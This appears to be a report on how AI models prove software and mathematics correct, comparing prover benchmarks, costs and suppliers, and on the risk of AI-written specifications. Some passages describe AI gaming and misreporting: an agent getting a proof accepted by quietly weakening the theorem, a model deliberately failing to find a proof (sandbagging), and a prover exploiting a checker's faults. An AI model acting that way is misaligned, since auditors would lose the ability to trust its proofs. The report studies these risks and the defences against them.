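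Both tests took their theorems from a finished project. People had already written the definitions, chosen the supporting lemmas and split the argument into manageable theorems. None of this would exist for a new kernel, and producing it was presumably a large part of the eleven person-years.

Results on small, self-contained programs have improved much faster. VeriContest, published in May 2026, is a set of 1,007 competitive-programming problems in Rust. Each has an expert-reviewed specification, a working program, and a proof in Verus, a verifier that combines an automatic solver with hints from the programmer. VeriContest tested ten frontier models on writing the proofs, given the specifications and programs. The best, GPT-5.5, produced an accepted proof for 13.95% of the problems in one attempt.

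*Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, October 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 proved all 1,325 Lean theorems that the researchers had translated from the 1,007 problems in the VeriContest benchmark. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20, and the whole run took about 35 hours and cost $1,792.

These two results are not directly comparable. Opus could run Lean any number of times for up to three hours per theorem and submit up to 40 versions. Serbanuta and colleagues built the verifier they were testing, and their result depends on the translation being accurate. They ran 19,555 test cases through the translated programs and found no disagreement with the originals. The benchmark's tests confirmed 658 of the translated specifications but could not check the other 349. An AI agent reviewed those instead, some only by sampling.

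In *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026) found much more room for improvement on what looks like the same kind of task. They built a system around Claude Fable 5 in which agents delegate parts of a proof to other agents, using more than 300 for the hardest proofs. It proved or disproved all 189 statements in VERINA, a benchmark of small verified programs, and 597 of 600 in NTP4VC, which draws on industrial verification. The best score they cite from an earlier study of NTP4VC is 3%.

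Since these benchmarks were nearly solved, the researchers made a harder one. Agents wrote Rust solutions to programming puzzles, a tool translated the solutions into Lean, and another agent wrote 11,533 statements about them. The translated programs keep the complications of real code, so a proof must show, for example, that no addition exceeds the maximum size of a number and that no loop reads past the end of a list. The system proved 52.7% of a sample of 2,000 statements with a limit of 30 minutes each. It proved 84.1% of the statements about edge cases and 31.0% of the explicit contracts, which state what a function requires and guarantees.

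One group proved everything and the other about half, although both used short Rust programs and versions of the same translation tool. The statements themselves are a likelier cause of the gap than the time limit or the choice of model. Every VeriContest problem has a known proof, whereas some of the 943 statements that the other system could not settle may be false. That system could also try to disprove statements, but a false statement with a rare counterexample can be as hard to disprove as a true one is to prove. The time limit explains little, because nine in ten of Opus's proofs took under nine minutes. The choice of model probably explains little either, since Fable 5.1, a newer version of the model that Ganguly and colleagues used, proved all ten VeriContest theorems that Serbanuta and colleagues gave it.

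### Writing the program and the proof together

A model that writes the program as well as the proof can choose a program that is easy to verify. Fisher and colleagues drew this lesson from systems that people had verified by hand. Anyone verifying existing code has to infer its developers' intentions from the code and its documentation, while people who write the code and proof together already know what they intended.

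*A benchmark for vericoding* (September 2025) gave models formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. The share of tasks that at least one model solved was 82.2% in Dafny (a language with a built-in automatic verifier), 44.2% in Verus and 26.8% in Lean. The paper attributes the gap between Dafny and Verus to Dafny treating numbers as ideal mathematical objects, while Verus proofs have to account for the limits of the machine. It attributes Lean's low score mainly to models having trained on mathematical proofs rather than proofs about code.

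The VeriContest results for GPT-5.5 show that proving was still the weak point in the spring of 2026. The model wrote a correct program from a description for 92.18% of the problems, but completed the whole task, including the specification and proof, for only 5.29%. Proving is no longer an obstacle for Opus 5.5 on that benchmark, at least when it uses Lean and can make repeated attempts.

Most benchmarks that require AI models to write both a program and its proof use exercises. *P³* (2026) compares eight benchmarks, including five of this kind. Of those five, only the paper's own benchmark draws on real software libraries.

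For larger programs, the evidence comes from individual projects. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had AI agents write and verify security software in Ada/SPARK, a language for critical systems. The agents implemented several cryptographic protocols, including TLS 1.3, which protects web traffic, and wrote a client for the Matrix messaging network. The verifier confirmed 49,280 proof obligations, the small claims it splits its work into. Philipp estimates that supervising the agents cost 20 to 40 times less than comparable verification by hand.

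The guarantees were weaker than seL4's. The agents proved functional correctness (that the code does what its specification says) only for selected cryptographic components. For the rest, they proved that the program cannot fail with a run-time error. Philipp also found defects that the verifier could not detect, and handled them with known-answer tests, trials with other software, or human review.

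### Keeping a large system verified

Proofs of real software need maintenance. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* reports that the seL4 team needed about a person-year to update its proofs after adding one feature to the kernel. It also quotes a long-standing objection that researchers might spend two or three years verifying an important program, but only if they could be sure it would not change. AI could answer this objection by making it easier to redo proofs when the program changes.

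AI agents can produce proofs on this scale. *Ripple* (2026) is a Lean library about chemical reaction networks, which are sets of reactions that can carry out computations. It has about 768,000 lines, more than the seL4 proof, and AI agents using publicly available models from Anthropic and OpenAI wrote essentially all of them. For most of the library, the agents worked directly from published papers while people gave directions and reviewed the results. One part also needed mathematical ideas from people at key steps. Line counts are a crude measure because AI-written proofs can be long-winded. Engineers also don't have to update this library to match changes in software that customers use.

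*CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes how parallel coding agents ported CompCert to Lean in six weeks. The original took three person-years, but Leroy had to invent the specification and the structure of the argument, while the agents had a finished proof to follow.

*AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs* (2026) is a better guide to maintenance. CertiGC is a garbage collector, a program that reclaims memory other programs no longer need. Adding support for data that programs can modify in place had made the collector's old invariant false, so the existing proof strategy no longer worked. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, under human supervision, had to replace the invariant without changing the final theorem. The paper warns that an agent can get a proof accepted by quietly weakening the theorem or adding a condition to it. Serbanuta and colleagues prevented this by rejecting any proof whose theorem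 statement differed from the original by even one byte.

Of these projects, only Ripple is on the scale of seL4, and none offers guarantees as deep for a widely used system. Heiser (2026), who is not a neutral judge because he helped create seL4, calls the breadth and depth of its verification "still unrivalled". Specialists are still extending that verification. According to seL4's website, the company Proofcraft has proved that the version for 64-bit Arm processors keeps applications' information confidential.

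### From competition mathematics to software

AI provers first became known for competition mathematics. Ganguly and colleagues' system solved 669 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench, which come from a university competition. The team could not rule out that Fable 5's training data included informal solutions to some of these problems. Such solutions would not invalidate Lean's check, but they could make the score overstate how well the model would do on new problems.

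Mathematical skill carried over to software slowly at first. In 2025, specialised provers already scored above 90% on miniF2F, a benchmark of school competition problems. But in results collected by Ganguly and colleagues, such provers proved only 15.9 to 24.3% of VERINA and 2 to 3% of NTP4VC, two software benchmarks. General models scored only slightly lower on both. A competition problem is self-contained and often depends on one clever idea, whereas a theorem about software may need no such idea but can involve dozens of definitions from the same project, an invariant for every loop and the arithmetic of a particular processor.

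For short programs, the gap has since largely closed. The best reported score on VERINA for a single attempt was 4.9% when the benchmark was published in 2025, and Ganguly and colleagues' system has now settled every statement in it. The evidence is less clear for code that belongs to a larger project. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) reports that AI agents without special tools solved 93 to 100 of the 100 tasks tested from VeriSoftBench, a set of 500 tasks with theorems taken from existing software-verification projects. As with seL4, people had already planned the surrounding project. The 2026 studies are therefore stronger evidence that AI can prove well-posed theorems than that it can organise the verification of a new system.

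### Better models or better tools

The clearest evidence that newer models prove more comes from tests that change only the model. Serbanuta and colleagues gave ten theorems to nine models under the same conditions. Claude Haiku 4.5 proved none in 43 attempts. Its successor, Haiku 5.5, proved eight at the lowest reasoning effort and all ten at every higher setting. Ten theorems is a small sample, but the difference is too large to be chance. *VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025) shows a similar rise on proofs about real Rust systems. On two of its projects, success rose from 25% with OpenAI's o4-mini to 84% and 100% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Agentic Proof-Oriented Programming*, a tutorial for the proof language F*, dates the change to late 2025. It credits models such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, but especially their use in coding environments where they can run a checker, read its errors and try again.

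Tools made the larger difference in the seL4 experiments. The earlier system, which had a success rate below 10%, used fine-tuned models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. A later system by He and colleagues used models of about that size or smaller and reached 77.6% by adding step-by-step search, repair and Isabelle's automated provers, along with better training data.

It is harder to tell how much each factor contributed to the best results of October 2026. Ganguly and colleagues did not test Fable 5 without their elaborate system, because each configuration would have needed a full benchmark run. The rise on VeriContest from 13.95% to 100% reflects a newer model, repeated attempts and a switch from Verus to Lean. Serbanuta and colleagues also tried Opus 5.5 with Verus on the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs, and it proved all but one, so the switch to Lean was probably not the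 main cause of the rise.

ARIA has already chosen to rely on general models. Ammann writes that frontier AI progressed faster than expected, so the programme moved the £18m it had set aside for fine-tuning to its work on tools. Evidence since then mostly supports the decision, because general models now do much of what specialised ones did at the start of 2026.

Programmes that rely on general models don't always have to pay for the most capable one. Sonnet 5.5, at its lowest effort setting, proved all 50 of the VeriContest theorems on which Opus 5.5 had spent the most time. In another run, the cheaper GPT-6 Luna tried every theorem first, and Opus took over the 179 it failed to prove. This cut the recorded cost by 64% but raised the median proof time from about 3 minutes to 32.

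### Controllers with neural components

AI's ability to prove software correct does not show how well it can verify a neural network that controls a physical system. The usual way to verify such a network is to look for a certificate, a function that assigns a number to every state of the system. A Lyapunov function, for example, can show that a power grid returns to its normal frequency after a disturbance.

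A barrier function B shows that a system never enters an unsafe state. B must be at most 0 in every starting state and above 0 in every unsafe state, and no step may raise B from at most 0 to above 0. For the tank with one reading a minute, B(h) = h − 8.3 meets all three conditions and is the earlier invariant of 8.3 m in another form.

If the surroundings behave randomly, a supermartingale can limit the probability of failure. This is a function V that is never negative and whose expected value never rises from one step to the next. Suppose that in a storm the tank has just reached 8 m, and the pump is running. Each minute, the level rises by 0.5 m with probability 0.1 and falls by 0.5 m with probability 0.9. The question is how likely the tank is to exceed 10 m before the level drops below 8 m. Take

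V(h) = 9^(2(h − 8)),

which is 1 at 8 m. Each rise multiplies V by 9 and each fall divides it by 9, so its expected value after one minute is

0.1 × 9V + 0.9 × V/9 = V.

The average of V therefore stays at 1. At 10.5 m, the first level above the limit, V is 9⁵ = 59,049. Reaching that level with probability p would alone contribute 59,049p to the average, so p can be at most 1 in 59,049. This is below the limit of 1 in 10,000 that Dalrymple gives as an example in his 2024 thesis.

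Engineers usually can't guess such a function for a neural controller, so they train a second neural network to serve as B or V. Training penalises this network at sampled states where it breaks one of the conditions. A verifier must then confirm that the conditions hold at every state, including those that training never sampled. If it finds a violation, engineers can add that state to the training data and repeat the process. Ammann wants ARIA's tools to store certificates and counterexamples alongside the world model so that AI agents can do this at scale.

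The check becomes much harder as the number of variables grows. If a verifier divided each variable into 100 intervals, a system with two variables would have 10,000 boxes to check, and one with six would have a trillion. Good verifiers save work by using larger boxes where they can, but most of the neural certificates that researchers have fully verified are for small systems, such as pendulums and simplified drones. A real power grid has thousands of variables. Ammann calls neural certificates "a promising alternative approach" for such a grid but gives no example of one that works there. Her reading list includes research on combining certificates for separate parts of a system, which could reduce the work as dividing up software does.

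Frontier models matter less directly for verified control than for verified software. Training a certificate for a pendulum takes a small network and no language model, and the verifier's computing time often limits the size of the system that can be verified. A frontier model could help by choosing the form of the certificate, writing the training code or finding a good way to divide the system. Progress in language models may therefore extend verified control more slowly than it has extended verified software.

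Language models can also attempt conventional proofs about physical systems. *Contract-Aware Rescue of a Drifted Isabelle Development* (2026) describes a project on controlling a two-tank system. Its developers wrote nine Isabelle files with the definitions and main theorem statements, then used ChatGPT to search for the difficult proofs. ChatGPT found some of them but also failed many times. The project's history includes 23 stable versions and 36 broken ones. Isabelle accepted the final version, but that version no longer fully matched the original task. Isabelle's kernel had no record of which parts of the files the developers had allowed the repair process to change.

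## Open-weight provers and closed frontier models as suppliers of proofs

Closed models supplied most of the strongest software proofs of 2026, and a verified AI programme cannot copy or inspect those models. This matters less than it might for proofs, because a checker can verify a proof from any supplier. A programme could run a specialised prover with published parameters on its own computers, buy proofs from a company that keeps its system closed, or have a general model write and test Lean code. These suppliers differ greatly in how much they can prove and what they charge.

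### How developers train a specialised prover

A prover improves by attempting theorems, so its developers need a large supply of them in a formal language. Mathematicians have written far more problems in ordinary language than in Lean, so developers use a language model to translate them, a process called autoformalisation. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind used a version of Gemini, its general model, to turn about a million problems into about 80 million Lean statements for its closed prover, AlphaProof. An unfaithful translation did no harm there because AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove it, but in a verified AI programme the same mistake would produce a valid proof about the wrong system.

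Many of these theorems are too hard to prove in one go, so the next step is to split them. Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, explain how the Chinese company DeepSeek did this for a prover whose parameters it published. They gave each theorem to DeepSeek-V3, the company's general model, which struggled to write complete Lean proofs but could plan them. It wrote a sketch made up of intermediate claims, with a placeholder wherever a proof was missing. For the water tank, such a sketch might contain these claims:

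- The level at the first reading is at most 8.3 m.
- If the level is at most 8.3 m at one reading, it is at most 8.3 m at the next.
- A level of at most 8.3 m is below 10 m.

A much smaller model with 7 billion parameters then tried to prove each claim separately, using the earlier claims as assumptions. Once it had proved them all, their proofs could be combined into a proof of the original theorem. Ren and colleagues paired several hundred of these combined proofs with DeepSeek-V3's reasoning and used them to start training a prover with 671 billion parameters. They also added the separate claims to the training problems. Easier problems like these help because a prover that fails at everything gets no signal about what to do differently.

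DeepSeek-Prover-V2 writes a whole proof and starts again from scratch if Lean rejects it, while AlphaProof works one tactic at a time. After each tactic, Lean reports what remains to be proved, and a network of 3 billion parameters suggests several next tactics and estimates how many more the proof needs. A search algorithm spends most of its effort on the most promising branches. If a tactic splits the goal into parts, the search has to prove every part, so it judges the goal's difficulty by the hardest part. In the tank proof, the induction step splits into a case with the pump off and a case with it on. If one case needed three more tactics and the other ten, the search would treat the goal as needing ten more.

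In the last stage, the prover is trained by reinforcement learning, and Lean checks its proofs. In each round, Ren and colleagues had the prover write 32 proofs for each of 256 theorems, and gave a reward of 1 for every proof that Lean accepted and 0 for the others. The training algorithm compares the proofs of the same theorem. If 8 of the 32 are correct, the average reward is 0.25, so training makes those 8 more likely and the other 24 less likely. If all 32 fail, there is nothing to compare, so the researchers chose theorems that were hard but within the model's reach. They found that the final proofs often departed from the prover's own plan, and corrected this with an extra reward, early in training, for including every planned claim.

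AlphaProof learned from disproofs as well as proofs. For the hardest problems, it also kept learning after its main training ended. A generator wrote many variants of each problem, such as simpler or more general versions, and AlphaProof trained on these until it could solve the original. Hubert and colleagues call this test-time reinforcement learning.

### What the two provers achieved, and what overtook them

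DeepSeek-Prover-V2 proved 88.9% of the 244 test problems in miniF2F, a benchmark of school competition problems, with up to 8,192 attempts at each. It proved 82.4% with 32 attempts, so 256 times as many attempts added only about 16 problems. More attempts evidently help little when a theorem is beyond a prover's abilities. On PutnamBench, a benchmark of university competition problems, Ren and colleagues counted 49 of 658 problems as solved. Wizwand's *Formal Theorem Proving on PutnamBench September 2025*, a collection of published scores, lists 47.

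AlphaProof did far better but used much more computing. Its main training took about 80,000 chip-days on Google's AI chips, equivalent to 20 days on 4,000 chips. Hubert and colleagues tested it on the PutnamBench problems from even-numbered years since 1990, which they had kept out of training. It proved 27.9% of them with two minutes on one chip per problem, 39.4% with 12 hours, and 56.1% with test-time training that averaged 500 chip-days per problem. Test-time training used a thousand times as much computing as the 12-hour runs and proved 17 percentage points more of the problems.

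At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, an earlier version of AlphaProof proved three of the six problems, after two to three days of test-time training on each. Together with a fourth solution from a separate geometry system, these proofs scored enough for a silver medal. Experts had translated the problems into Lean by hand. When a problem required finding an answer before proving it, Gemini 1.5 Pro proposed hundreds of candidates, and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones.

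Other systems soon passed both provers. By December 2025, according to Wizwand's *Formal Theorem Proving on PutnamBench*, Seed-Prover 1.5 from the Chinese company ByteDance had solved 580 problems, or 87.9%. In August 2026 Aleph Prover, a closed system from Logical Intelligence, solved all 672 problems in the benchmark. The system that Ganguly and colleagues built around the general model Claude Fable 5 had solved all but three. AlphaProof may also have a successor. Engineer News (2026), an anonymous site, reports that "AlphaProof Nexus" has solved nine open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but that claim needs a better source.

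### Today's suppliers on the same tests

PutnamBench scores come mostly from the developers of each system, who choose their own time limits and budgets. This widely used benchmark has also changed. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* (2026) reports that Aleph, which could read the original English problems, found 28 Lean statements, about 4% of the benchmark's hand-written set, that did not match them. The company checked each correction by hand, and the benchmark's maintainers accepted all 28.

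*ProofBench* gives a better comparison because Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, runs the test itself. It uses 100 private problems from advanced undergraduate and graduate mathematics, with Lean statements that experts wrote and reviewed. Each general model has 40 turns to search Lean's mathematics library, run code and submit one proof, without internet access. The table combines the ProofBench results of 29 October 2026 with the PutnamBench scores.

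| Supplier | Type | PutnamBench | ProofBench | Cost per ProofBench problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | Open, specialised | 49 of 658 | No result | – |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | Open, specialised | 86 (13.4%) | No result | – |
| Hilbert with gpt-oss-120b | Hybrid, open planner | 88 (13.3%) | No result | – |
| Hilbert with Gemini 2.5 Pro | Hybrid, closed planner | 462 (70%) | No result | – |
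| AlphaProof | Closed, specialised | 56.1% of a test subset | No result | – |
| Aristotle | Closed, specialised | – | 86% | Not published |
| Aleph Prover | Closed, specialised | 672 of 672 | 100% | $9.35 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Closed, general | – | 100% | $0.56 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Closed, general | – | 99% | $0.23 |
| Kimi K3 | Open, general | – | 87% | $1.65 |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | Open, general | – | 70% | $0.25 |

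Closed general models now match or beat the specialised systems on ProofBench for much less money. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 also scored 100%, for $0.96 and $2.70 a problem. Aleph failed on one problem, a theorem in algebraic geometry, when its limit was $75 per problem. It proved the theorem for $113 in a second run, after its developer asked Vals AI to raise the limit, and so reached 100%. On PutnamBench, Aleph's average cost was $73.98 per problem and its highest was $1,468.74. These figures include failed attempts, except those made before a faulty statement was corrected.

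Aristotle, a closed system from Harmonic, is harder to rank because Vals AI could not switch off its web search. It searched on 60 of the 100 problems and solved all 40 of the others, so all its failures were on problems where it had searched.

The top scores can also depend on what counts as a proof. ProofBench allows proofs in which Lean runs compiled code and accepts the result without checking it, which a careful recipient might refuse. Vals AI initially rejected such proofs, then reversed its decision, which changed the scores of seven models by one problem each. A one-problem difference between two leading suppliers therefore means little to a gatekeeper with stricter rules.

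Specialised systems still lead on harder material. Lean hosts a public benchmark of difficult theorems that mathematicians have proved but that are hard to write out formally. Anyone can submit solutions, which comparator, the checking tool described earlier, verifies automatically. ByteDance's Seed Prover led the leaderboard in June 2026 with 45 problems solved, and by November Axiom Math's Axiom Prover led with 264. The ranking counts problems solved and ignores cost, so it does not show whether a general model would have done as well with the same budget. It is also unfair to Aristotle, because the organiser usually left out any problem that Aristotle could solve in a single query.

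Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* reports that AxiomProver solved 8 of the 12 problems in the December 2025 Putnam competition before it ended, and the other 4 in the following days. The first problem took 110 minutes and 7 million tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, and the finished proof had 652 lines.

Hybrid provers depend heavily on the model that plans the proof. Hilbert combines a general model, which breaks a theorem into steps, with a small specialised prover for the details. It solved 462 PutnamBench problems when the general model was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is closed. With gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, it solved 88, only two more than Goedel-Prover-V2 solved without a planner. If nothing else changed, more than four fifths of the solutions depended on the quality of the closed planner. In a January 2026 message in the Zulip Chat Archive,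 Thomas Zhu named Hilbert as probably the strongest prover with open code and parameters. That was reasonable at the time, but a programme that adopted Hilbert because it was open would have had to accept the lower score.

Low scores among open general models can also be misleading, because some models run out of turns before they submit anything. DeepSeek V4 scored only 16%, but Vals AI found that nearly every proof it submitted was correct. A programme running its own copy of the model could allow more turns or train it to finish, so the score understates what DeepSeek V4 could contribute.

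### Proofs from a model that nobody outside could use

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, many of them with Lean proofs, from a model it had not released. The collection covers 372 groups of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company posed about 4,000 problems to the model and published the results it considered significant. OpenAI did not disclose the model's name or the prompts. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, citing *Scientific American*, reports that nearly every result came from a single AI agent answering a single prompt. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

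Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew the three manuscripts within 24 hours of releasing them. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* attributes the withdrawals to a sign error that invalidated the argument in one paper and affected two related ones. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts to correct proofs, hypotheses or citations.

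Lean would catch a sign error, because the step containing it would fail to check. But only about 42% of the main results have a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some of the rest to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Where there is a Lean proof, a mathematician can run the checker without knowing anything about the model. For the other results, somebody has to read the argument, and the quality of the writing varies widely. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts "AI slop" (*basura de IA*).

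Outsiders have so far scrutinised the work mostly by reading manuscripts. Press reports up to the end of November describe errors that readers found but do not mention anyone independently re-running the Lean files.

Even a successful re-run would leave some questions open, as an earlier OpenAI result shows. In September the company published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, as a paper with a Lean proof. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof does not match the paper's argument. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

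This is awkward for mathematics but probably not fatal, since one valid proof is enough. In a verified AI programme it would be a warning to auditors, who would often receive a certificate and an explanation of why the system is safe, both written by the same model. The checker covers only the certificate, so an auditor who relied on the explanation could misunderstand what made the system safe and approve a change that made it unsafe.

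A supplier also has to release its proofs. On 26 October OpenAI announced that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework used in particle physics, exists in the strict mathematical sense. The company has reportedly kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. Until the committee releases the proof, outsiders can't check the claim.

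Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve as well. This would help anyone planning to rely on such a model, because the published successes do not show how likely it is to prove the next theorem. Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026) reports that an independent advisory group of mathematicians, which OpenAI consulted about the release, does not endorse testing advanced problems on closed models that scientists cannot use, and has asked companies to stop. Mathematicians can check a finished proof from such a model, but they cannot ask it for a variant. A programme that has to verify its controller again after every change would need a supplier that provides proofs on request.

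### A prover that knows only mathematics

Dalrymple and colleagues suggested in 2024 that a programme could instead train a narrow prover using only mathematics and a theorem prover. Its training data would contain nothing about people, companies or power grids.

The checker already rejects false proofs from any model, so the case for a narrow prover must rest on other benefits. A general model that recognised a particular company's controller could deliberately fail to find the proof, and this would be hard to tell from an honest failure. A narrow prover would process only symbols, so it would have no basis for treating one controller differently from another. It would also have little information about the computer it runs on or the people who read its output. Like any model trained against a checker, it might still learn to exploit the checker's faults.

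A prover can find proofs without knowledge of the world, since everything a proof may use is in the formal statement and the libraries it relies on. For the tank, a prover can work out the invariant of 8.3 m from the threshold of 8 m and the inflow limit of 0.3 m without knowing what a tank is. On a power grid, though, an engineer's knowledge of which quantities tend to move together could greatly shorten the search.

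AlphaProof comes closest to testing the proposal. Its network was trained on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, then on about 300,000 steps from human-written Lean proofs, and finally on its own attempts. However, a general model translated its training problems and proposed answers at the Olympiad. These tasks produce statements and guesses, not proofs, so a narrow prover could use the results without being exposed to the general model's other knowledge. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 is further from the proposal because its 671-billion-parameter model started out as a general language model.

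General models have nevertheless performed better so far. AlphaProof proved 56.1% of its PutnamBench test problems with a very large budget, and a system built on a general model later proved nearly all of the benchmark. The comparison is uneven because the general model is newer, had much more pretraining, and may have seen informal solutions in training. No published experiment has given a narrow prover the resources of a 2026 frontier model, so the proposal remains untested at that scale rather than refuted.

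Money is the larger obstacle. A company can spread the cost of training a general model over millions of customers, while a narrow prover would have few buyers. Hubert and colleagues write that training on AlphaProof's scale is probably beyond most academic groups. They add that their successes came from problems that draw on a fixed library of concepts, whereas research mathematics keeps adding new ones. Verifying a new kind of system would also require new concepts, since someone has to define the system before anyone can prove things about it. A programme should therefore treat a narrow prover as a fallback in case general models are untrustworthy or unavailable, and expect weaker proofs from it at present.

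### When an open prover is a real substitute

An open prover can already substitute for a closed frontier model when the theorem is short and someone else has done the planning. The small models that He and colleagues trained did well on seL4 theorems under these conditions, and repairing proofs after a minor software change is often work of this kind. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 14 GB and fits on one graphics card, while the full-size DeepSeek-Prover-V2 would need about 1.3 TB. Running the prover in-house also lets an operator keep its designs private, which a grid company may value more than a slightly higher benchmark score.

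For complete theorems at graduate level, the best open substitute is now a general model. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports that the Chinese company published the parameters of Kimi K3, which it had announced in mid-July 2026. Kimi K3 proved 87 of the 100 problems on ProofBench, while two closed models of about the same age, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, proved 83 and 95. The open frontier was therefore probably no more than a few months behind when Kimi K3 appeared. By the end of October, several closed models had reached 99% or 100%, and ProofBench cannot show how much further ahead they are because they have solved all or nearly all of its problems. Kimi K3.1 Pro has since reached 91%, but the ProofBench table does not show whether its parameters are public.

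The open-weight Kimi K3 cost three times as much per problem as the closed Claude Sonnet 5.5 and took 35 minutes on average, compared with 6.

The gap grows with the length of the proof. Aleph's proofs on PutnamBench contained 18 lemmas on average. As a rough illustration, suppose one prover succeeds on each lemma 99% of the time and another 87% of the time, independently and with no help after a failure. The stronger prover would complete all 18 lemmas about 83% of the time (0.99¹⁸), and the weaker one about 8% (0.87¹⁸). The true difference is smaller because real systems can split a difficult lemma again or try another route. Still, a prover that looks nearly as good on single problems may be a poor choice for a long verification project.

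Open specialised provers are much further behind on the available evidence. Goedel-Prover-V2 solved 13.4% of PutnamBench in 2025, and closed systems have since solved all of it. Specialised provers of that generation also trailed far behind Ganguly and colleagues' system on proofs about software. Neither Goedel-Prover-V2 nor DeepSeek-Prover-V2 appears on ProofBench, so it is unknown how well they would do there with modern tools.

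For now, a programme could sensibly let an open model attempt every lemma first and send only the failures to a closed one. On ProofBench, it would have bought 13 proofs instead of 100, though this would have saved no money at Kimi K3's current prices. The list of failures would also show which parts of the programme's work depend on a supplier it does not control.

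## Specifications written by AI

A programme can switch between suppliers of proofs because the same checker verifies them all, but no checker can verify in the same way that a theorem statement captures what people want. Somebody has to turn what they want into a formal specification. In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) of Microsoft Research argues that this step will decide whether AI makes software more reliable or only more plentiful. Lahiri calls the distance between what a user means and what a program does the "intent gap".

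His example is a request to remove duplicates from a list of numbers. Given the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, one user may want 1, 2, 3, 4, while another may want 1, 3, 4 because the 2 appeared twice. A human programmer could ask which result the user wants, but a language model typically writes tidy code that keeps one copy of each number. A formal specification would at least make the choice explicit. For example, it could require that every number in the result occurs exactly once in the original list, which rules out the first reading, though only the user knows whether that is the right choice.

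A checker compares two formal objects, such as a program and a specification. Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM driven User Intent Formalization*, points out that no algorithm can check a specification against a user's intent, because the intent is informal. Writing the intent down formally would only produce another text that someone had to check against the intent.

### Valid proofs of the wrong statement

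The tank's specification requires only that the level never exceed 10 m, so a pump that runs all the time satisfies it. Inflow adds at most 0.3 m a minute and the pump removes 0.5 m, so the level falls by at least 0.2 m a minute, and a tank that starts just below 8 m is dry within 40 minutes. The proof that the level stays under 10 m takes one line, and any checker would accept it. The gatekeeper workflow could even favour this controller, because it rewards controllers that are easy to verify. Nothing in the workflow discourages it unless the training also penalises an empty tank.

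Software specifications can fail in the same way. Suppose a sorting program must return a list in which no number is smaller than the one before it. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this, because nothing in the list is out of order. It still passes if every number in the output must also come from the input. If the output must also be as long as the input, the empty list fails, but a program could turn 3, 1, 2 into 1, 1, 1. The usual solution is to require the output to be a permutation of the input, which means that it contains the same numbers, each as many times as before.

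Experts can also miss gaps in specifications written by AI. Lahiri describes a specification that GPT-4 wrote for finding the elements that two lists have in common. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists and no element to appear twice. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but an automated test then showed that the empty list always satisfies it, because it never requires the result to contain all the shared elements. Replacing "if" with "if and only if", a change of one symbol, corrected the specification.

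### What AI can contribute

AI models can already write useful first drafts of specifications. Many specifications of programs consist of a precondition, which states what the program may assume about its input, and a postcondition, which states what must be true of its output. Lahiri reports that, in a test on hundreds of real bugs from large Java projects, postconditions written by language models caught one bug in eight, including some missed by Daikon, an older tool that infers rules from a program's runs. Daikon can describe only what a program does, while a language model can also use the documentation to infer what it should do.

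Translation works best when the source text is already precise. In another project that Lahiri describes, AI agents translated internet standards written in prose into a formal language called 3D, and corrected each draft with the help of tests generated from it. A verified compiler then turned the specifications into parsers, programs that read incoming data, for 20 standard network formats. Standards documents spell out nearly every detail because many companies have to build compatible products from them, whereas hospitals rarely define acceptable risk that precisely.

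When the operator's wishes are vague, AI may help more by asking questions. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI systems could propose specifications, criticise them, and find cases that one candidate allows and another forbids. For the tank, a model might propose "never above 10 m" and "always between 2 m and 10 m". A solver could then produce a scenario in which the tank runs dry, which only the second specification forbids. The operator would just have to say whether a dry tank is acceptable, without reading either formula.

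TiCoder, a research tool that Lahiri helped develop, already does something similar for small programs. It generates several versions of the requested program, looks for inputs on which their outputs differ, and asks the user which output is right. If the user wants the elements shared by two lists, TiCoder might ask whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. If the user says no, TiCoder discards every version that keeps repeated elements. This approach takes a lot of computation for large programs, because the tool has to generate enough different versions to expose each ambiguity.

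### Testing a specification before relying on it

A specification can be too strict and reject correct behaviour, or too loose and accept incorrect behaviour. Researchers call it complete if it rejects all incorrect behaviour. It is faithful to a requirement if it allows exactly what the requirement allows.

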